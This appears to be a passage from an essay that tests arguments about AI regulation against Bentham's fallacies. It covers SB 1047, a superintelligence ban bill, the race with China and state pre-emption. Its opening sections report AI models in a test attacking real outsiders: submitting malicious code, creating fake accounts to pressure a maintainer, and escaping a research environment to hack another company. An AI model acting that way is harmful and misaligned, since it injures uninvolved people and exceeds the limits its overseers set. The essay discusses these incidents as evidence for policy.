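The year after Clark's talk, a British test produced more direct evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, gave several of them a cybersecurity exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* says that a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet in 10 of the exercise's 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted, but AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) calls it a serious incident.

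In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the situation to find out what had gone wrong. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 often concluded on poor grounds that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

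This is a specific mischief in Bentham's sense, since a model attacked outsiders while pursuing a narrow task. The test also gives a frequency, about one run in five for this model on this exercise, whereas Clark had only a possibility he couldn't rule out. The frequency is weak evidence about ordinary use, because every run used the same exercise and the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and run them without some of their usual safeguards. An attack on a software project also doesn't show that AI systems will want to redesign themselves.

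The incident most directly supports better containment and monitoring. The institute has since tightened both, and no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three earlier ones partly to poor operational security, and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Better containment would limit the damage from these faults in the models but would not correct them.

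### A warning with the details withheld

Outsiders can read the institute's account and argue with it. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, by contrast, did not show their evidence when they announced in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that each had discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography the internet relies on. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer standards meant to withstand quantum computers. These standards rest on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses.

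Governments had already confirmed part of this. On 2 December the US National Security Agency warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use, but gave no details. The next day, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, but would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

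The warning meets Bentham's rule better than "Here it comes!" did, because the companies named a kind of harm, a remedy, and a reason the remedy should work. But the public can't tell how likely the harm is or how far it would spread, and this vagueness caused confusion at once. Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic had published research on a theoretical quantum attack against the newer standards, and it was unclear whether the NSA meant that research. Anyone who guessed that it did would have lost confidence in the systems the NSA wanted people to adopt. Whitehouse had to explain that the new discovery concerned other algorithms.

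The companies have a better reason to be vague than Bentham's judge had, because details could help an attacker. Whether confidential checking can replace public detail depends largely on the kind of claim. A competent examiner who is given a mathematical attack on a cipher can usually find out whether it works. Clark's fear about future systems is a forecast, so no examiner could settle it this way, however many confidential documents Anthropic shared.

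The British confirmation may not be a fully independent check, because Whitehouse's agency learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The agency was also already pressing organisations to move their most important systems by the end of 2030, and Whitehouse used the discovery to insist that its deadlines weren't optional. But the agency didn't bring the deadlines forward, and Whitehouse said that there was no immediate threat and that people should not worry about their bank accounts. Someone trying to frighten the public into agreement would be unlikely to say that. The two companies have brought forward their own move to the first half of 2027, which is some evidence that they believe the warning, since moving sooner is a burden to them.

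People can sometimes convince the public without revealing a method. Someone who can break a cipher can prove it by decoding a message that a sceptic encrypted. But this would reveal which cipher is weak, and it wouldn't work if the weakness were real but not yet practical to exploit.

Confidential checking is probably enough for the measure the companies want. Organisations already had a reason to adopt the newer standards, because quantum computers may one day break the old ones. Whitehouse says that about 70 per cent of British internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption. If the warning proves exaggerated, organisations will mostly have done necessary work too early. A government that wanted to use secret evidence to justify closing down a line of research would need much stronger checks and a plan to publish the evidence once it was safe. Anthropic and OpenAI have given no date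 for publishing their evidence.

### Disclosure, proof of safety and a halt

Bentham's rule applies to one measure at a time, and people who warn about AI ask for very different measures. A duty to disclose is the easiest to defend. It costs a large company fairly little, and it addresses a definite problem, since companies may know about failures that outsiders can't see. Even a rather vague fear can support such a duty, because disclosure is a form of inquiry, and inquiry takes less danger to justify than a ban does. Its supporters still have to say what information is missing, as Clark did. A published safety protocol gives only part of the information, because it describes what a company intends to do, not what happened when the company tested its models.

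Reversing the burden of proof is harder to justify. Under the Hawaii proposal, the maker of a spam filter would have to prove its safety, just like the maker of a model that can attack computer networks. Nobody has alleged a specific mischief from the spam filter, so the general rule fails Bentham's test. A legislature could instead apply the reversed burden only to models that can carry out cyberattacks and act on the internet without supervision, and the AISI incident would then be the specific mischief. The legislature would still have to decide what counts as proof. As Järviniemi and colleagues point out, a model's invalid justifications for its actions can make its behaviour in simulated tests harder to interpret. If no available test can establish that a model is safe, requiring proof of safety amounts to a ban, and supporters of the requirement should defend it as a ban.

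A general halt to development would give up the most, including the new medicines and safer cars that Reason expects from AI. To justify a halt, supporters have to name a harm that comes from developing more capable models at all, and that better containment or limits on release would not prevent. Clark did not ask for a halt, but he described a possible harm of this kind when he imagined AI systems designing their successors to suit themselves. His warning is too specific to be a hobgoblin argument, and it would strengthen the case for waiting if the result were irreversible, but he did not say how likely it was. Supporters would also have to show that a halt would reduce the danger even though, as Anthropic and OpenAI observe, American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research.

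OpenAI's halt in the summer of 2026 was much narrower. According to Kahn, it paused parts of its AI training for two weeks after its models broke out of a research environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. It kept some of its largest training runs on hold for longer while it introduced closer monitoring and stricter limits on internet access. OpenAI could name the incident that caused the pause and the controls it wanted before resuming. Supporters of a general halt would need to say what would allow development to start again.

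## The case that resistance to AI regulation fits the description

Opponents of AI regulation resemble the people Bentham mocked more than people who warn about AI do, because the opponents are usually arguing against a proposed law. Many of them predict in general terms that a bill will harm innovation or lead to defeat in a race with China, without saying which clause would cause this.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes the American vice president, J.D. Vance, who told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". Nobody favours excessive regulation, so the warning doesn't help anyone decide about a particular bill. Bentham's objector also retreated to a claim nobody could dispute when he said he opposed only violent and dangerous changes. In fairness, Vance was speaking about regulation in general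 and may have had specific clauses in mind.

### From a term of abuse to a term of praise

Bentham's opponents shouted "No innovation!", while opponents of AI laws complain that a bill will stifle innovation. Bentham's list of fallacies includes question-begging names, which are words that already contain the speaker's verdict, so that he never has to argue for it. Two of his examples are "improvement" and "innovation". Both words refer to something new, but in his day "improvement" implied that it was good and "innovation" that it was bad.

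Early Christian writers used the Latin *innovatio* for spiritual renewal, and "innovation" became mainly a term of abuse only after the Reformation. According to the historian Benoît Godin, the word gradually began to regain favor after the French Revolution, as people came to see innovation as a way to reach political and social goals, but it stopped being contested only in the last century. Most people now take it to mean new technology that makes a country richer.

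Today the word "innovation" can therefore beg the question in the opposite direction. A phone scam that clones a grandchild's voice is new, and a law that prevented it would literally reduce innovation, but nobody would count that as a loss. Someone who says that a bill will reduce innovation still has to say which new things people would lose and why they would want them. "Safety" can work the same way for the other side, since few legislators want to vote against it. California's SB 1047 invoked both in its title, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act.

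### A general case against new technology laws

The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson objects to most new laws about technology, whatever they contain. In *Law Proofing the Future*, he argues that lawmakers who want to "future-proof" the law have things backwards, and that it is "the future that must be preserved from the threat of law". On its own, this claim is an objection to every new technology law, much as "No innovation!" was an objection to every new law of any kind.

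Dickinson does give reasons, however. The article describes a cycle in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then regulate it. The Catholic Church called printing a "divine art" before deciding that it was dangerous, and novels, comic books, radio and video games all later caused panics. Dickinson also argues that legislators know less than the people who work with the technology, and that they listen most to large companies, which can shape the rules to suit themselves. Rulemaking, on this account, has become so slow that agencies leave outdated rules in place. Dickinson would rely mainly on existing general law, such as the law of contract, crime and compensation for injuries.

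He also gives an example of a specific harm from a specific law. Mississippi required social media platforms to verify their users' ages. Bluesky, a small competitor of the big platforms, stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it didn't have the means to comply. This example counts against any AI law that imposes the same fixed cost on small and large companies, but not against one like California's SB 53, which exempts small companies.

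The history of panics is weaker evidence because it consists of fears that now look silly and leaves out people who were right to worry about asbestos or leaded petrol. It shows that public alarm is a poor guide to danger, but not that the present alarm is mistaken. Dickinson's points about ignorance and lobbying apply to every technology bill, so they are reasons to read each one carefully but don't show which ones are bad. He does accept some new laws if they are "rare, modest, and general", which partly answers Bentham's demand that objectors draw a line.

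His points are a good reply to anyone who compares real markets with an ideal regulator, which the economist Harold Demsetz criticised in 1969 as the "nirvana" approach. But real courts have faults too. Bentham compared judge-made law to a man training his dog by waiting until it does something wrong and then beating it. Courts also mostly act after an injury, which is too late if the damage can't be repaired. The victim has to prove who caused it, which may be hard with AI because even developers often can't predict or explain what their systems produce, as Herbosch explains in *Beyond the False Dichotomy*. Herbosch also wants to build on existing law, but would add duties to keep good documentation and make clear who is accountable.

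### California's SB 1047

Opponents of SB 1047 in 2024 made both vague warnings and specific complaints that anyone could check. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the models down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage.

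OpenAI wrote to Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. The second prediction is specific enough to test. Wiener answered it well by pointing out that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, so a company could not have avoided it by moving its headquarters to Texas.

Fei-Fei Li, a leading computer scientist at Stanford, made more precise objections in Fortune that August. She wrote that the bill would hold the original developer liable when somebody else misused a model. She also feared that the shutdown requirement would deter people from building on open models, whose weights anyone can download, because the original developer might shut the models down. Li had founded an AI company with backing from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that was campaigning against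 the bill. That was a good reason to check her claims, but it does not show whether she was right.

The final text doesn't support her claim about shutdown. The requirement covered only models and copies that the developer controlled, so a university that had downloaded a model could have kept running it. She was partly right about liability. A developer would have been liable only for failing to take reasonable care, not for all misuse. But this duty extended to versions that other people had modified, unless they had spent more than $10 million on the changes. Anyone with a copy of an open model can remove its safeguards fairly cheaply. A company might therefore have been unable to release a very capable open model without breaking the law, which would have been a real loss for people who depend on open models.

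Specific complaints also changed the bill. Earlier drafts required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, and critics said founders could go to prison for an honest mistake. In August the legislature removed the criminal penalty and added the $10 million threshold. Bentham expected specific objections to work this way. In his example, the judge's figures gave the House a reason to raise the compensation.

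Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he warned of "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public good, but did not say which innovation. He also objected that smaller models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered. This criticism is specific, but it is a better argument for a broader law than for no law.

### The superintelligence bill

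Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a much more drastic measure on 3 September 2026 and introduced it later that month. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The bill has little chance of passing in the present Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), although several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed it.

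Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes a precise objection. It explains that the bill also prohibits anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "precursor" traits. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Yet when Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another of the six traits. By their own account, the bill would outlaw AI that companies already have.

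This objection easily meets Bentham's rule, since it names the harm and the clause that would cause it. It is also probably right. The clause covers AI that greatly accelerates research, so it could apply even if, as a defender might argue, a press release doesn't determine what a statute means and automating "the process" of research means automating all of it. Reason cites METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI used in research. It is debatable whether that counts as "greatly", and developers would want to know beforehand, because they could face prison for reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

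The summary suggests a milder intention. The new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which implies that some existing systems could stay in use once their developers had altered them. If that is what the sponsors want, they could amend the bill to protect owners who cooperate. But the summary also defines superintelligence broadly, including systems that match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A model that was as good as people at programming, translation and mathematics might qualify.

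Showing that the bill would ban existing AI does not show that the ban would be wrong, because the sponsors do want to stop advanced development. Reason also criticizes the bill for banning systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done, but the same objection would apply to Bentham's parapets. The phrase "could lead to" in the bill's definition of a precursor is more open to criticism because it sets no minimum probability, which is also the fault in the Hawaii bill's clause about speculative evidence.

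Other critics responded on the day of the announcement, before the sponsors had released the bill. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank in Washington, predicted that the bill would sacrifice medical and economic progress and "hand Beijing a strategic advantage". Its president, Daniel Castro, dismissed many of the worst risks as speculative and said that the ban rested on predictions about what AI might become. But his own claim that better AI "could accelerate medical breakthroughs" is also a prediction, and the sponsors are as entitled to make predictions as he is.

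In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Gary Marcus (2026) opposes the bill without condemning regulation. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023. He accepts that a pause might be necessary, perhaps for years, but rejects a permanent ban that only one country adopts.

### The race with China

Castro's warning about Beijing is more specific than "anarchy" was, and it is a serious objection to a unilateral halt. If American companies stop and Chinese companies don't, the Chinese companies will probably get ahead. Castro does not mention that the bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, though that effort might not succeed.

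People raise the same objection to much milder laws, where it needs more support. Publishing a safety plan takes little time, and someone who says that this could lose the race should estimate how long the delay would be and how much it would matter. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that countries must give up safety rules to win the race. He argues that this idea assumes that a lead in AI lasts, that regulation slows companies down a lot, and that going faster without safeguards makes a country more secure.

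He argues against the first by pointing out that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. The figures end in early 2025 and come from a single public ranking, but they do show that a lead can disappear quickly. A supporter of the race could answer that a small lead is a reason to hurry, since even a short delay might lose it. Settling this requires knowing what a country gains by being a few months ahead, which slogans about winning don't explain.

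Abiri's third point is that weaker rules would also help a country's enemies, for example by removing checks on who can order dangerous DNA sequences. He names a mechanism, so this isn't a hobgoblin argument. But he also writes that deregulation "guarantees" the deployment of AI systems nobody can control, and that claim requires far more evidence than the claim that such a danger is plausible.

He says the race argument is popular partly because technology companies prefer freedom to accountability. Like Sacks's charge against Anthropic, this point about their motives doesn't answer the argument. The industry's position has also become less uniform. In September 2026, Fortune listed the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among those at odds with President Trump over his resistance to more government oversight.

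### What regulation costs

Abiri also disputes the assumption that regulation slows innovation. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that well-designed ones often help companies, and he credits environmental standards with creating the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. Most of the research he cites is about environmental law, and one review he mentions found generally small effects on competitiveness. The phrase "well-designed" needs the same scrutiny as Vance's "excessive", because a regulation that damages an industry for no benefit was by definition badly designed.

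Herbosch argues, more modestly, that the choice between safety and innovation is a false one, and that both the European Union's broad AI Act and a ban on state regulation would fail by their own standards. He recommends a few narrow duties that bring most of the benefit at "minimal cost to innovation". Even these duties would hinder innovation slightly, and Bentham conceded that every law has some drawback.

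Economists have measured such effects in other fields. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen studied France, where many labour rules begin to apply when a company has 50 employees. The share of companies that innovate falls sharply just below that threshold. When demand rises, companies just below it also increase their innovation less than others do, apparently because growth would bring them under the rules. Using a model fitted to these data, the economists estimated that the rules reduce innovation across the economy by about 5 per cent, with the loss in small improvements rather than radical inventions.

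Someone who cites this study against an AI law has a real argument, though the study's number doesn't apply directly. French labour rules affect thousands of companies near the threshold, while few companies are close to spending $100 million on training a model. The study is more relevant to laws that would cover ordinary businesses using AI. Even then, one has to weigh the lost innovation against whatever the rules achieve.

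The evidence about the GDPR, Europe's privacy law, looks more dramatic. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. After the law took effect in 2018, about a third of the apps disappeared, and the number of new apps each quarter fell by half. The drop in new apps matters more than the disappearances, because nobody can tell in advance which new app will become popular. But the store serves the whole world, so there was no comparable group of unaffected apps, and other market changes may have contributed.

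An app can be one person's hobby, and a modest legal burden may make that person give up. A law that applied to every developer who builds on an AI model might have a similar effect. SB 1047 would have directly regulated only the few richest developers, so it was most likely to hurt users of open models, as Li argued. A critic who cites the GDPR evidence therefore has to show that the AI law in question would burden the same kind of people as the GDPR did.

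### The patchwork of state laws

In the United States, many opponents of AI regulation now object less to any single law than to having fifty different ones. They want federal pre-emption, in which a national law or policy overrides state ones. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing "any law or regulation" restricting AI, with some exceptions. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

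The Trump administration has since tried to get a similar result without Congress. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), an executive order of December 2025 created a group of government lawyers whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and it withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a statement that federal rules override a state law like Colorado's where the two conflict. None of these is a statute, and EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel state laws. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states had kept passing AI laws. But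 Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against the original.

The patchwork objection can meet Bentham's rule. If three states want a report on the same accident, each with a different form and deadline, a company does the work three times and the public learns little more. If one state requires what another forbids, the company can't obey both. But counting state laws doesn't show that either problem exists. Many laws differ only in strictness, so a company can satisfy all of them by following the strictest. The moratorium would have removed useful state laws along with contradictory ones, which makes it about as indiscriminate as the cry of "No innovation!"

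Congress has since moved towards a narrower version. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children and regulate businesses that use AI. Supporters can argue about actual duplication, because the bill specifies which duties would move to the federal government.

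On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in force. People in every state would get some protection, but companies still wouldn't have a single set of rules, and Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide whether a state law is stricter. The proposal separates two complaints that are usually made together. A company that objects only to the variety of state laws should accept a strict national standard in exchange for uniformity. A company that would accept only a "minimally burdensome" standard is objecting to the burden, and should say which duties are too heavy. Democrats take control of the House in January, so companies may soon have to choose between a strict national law and differing state laws.
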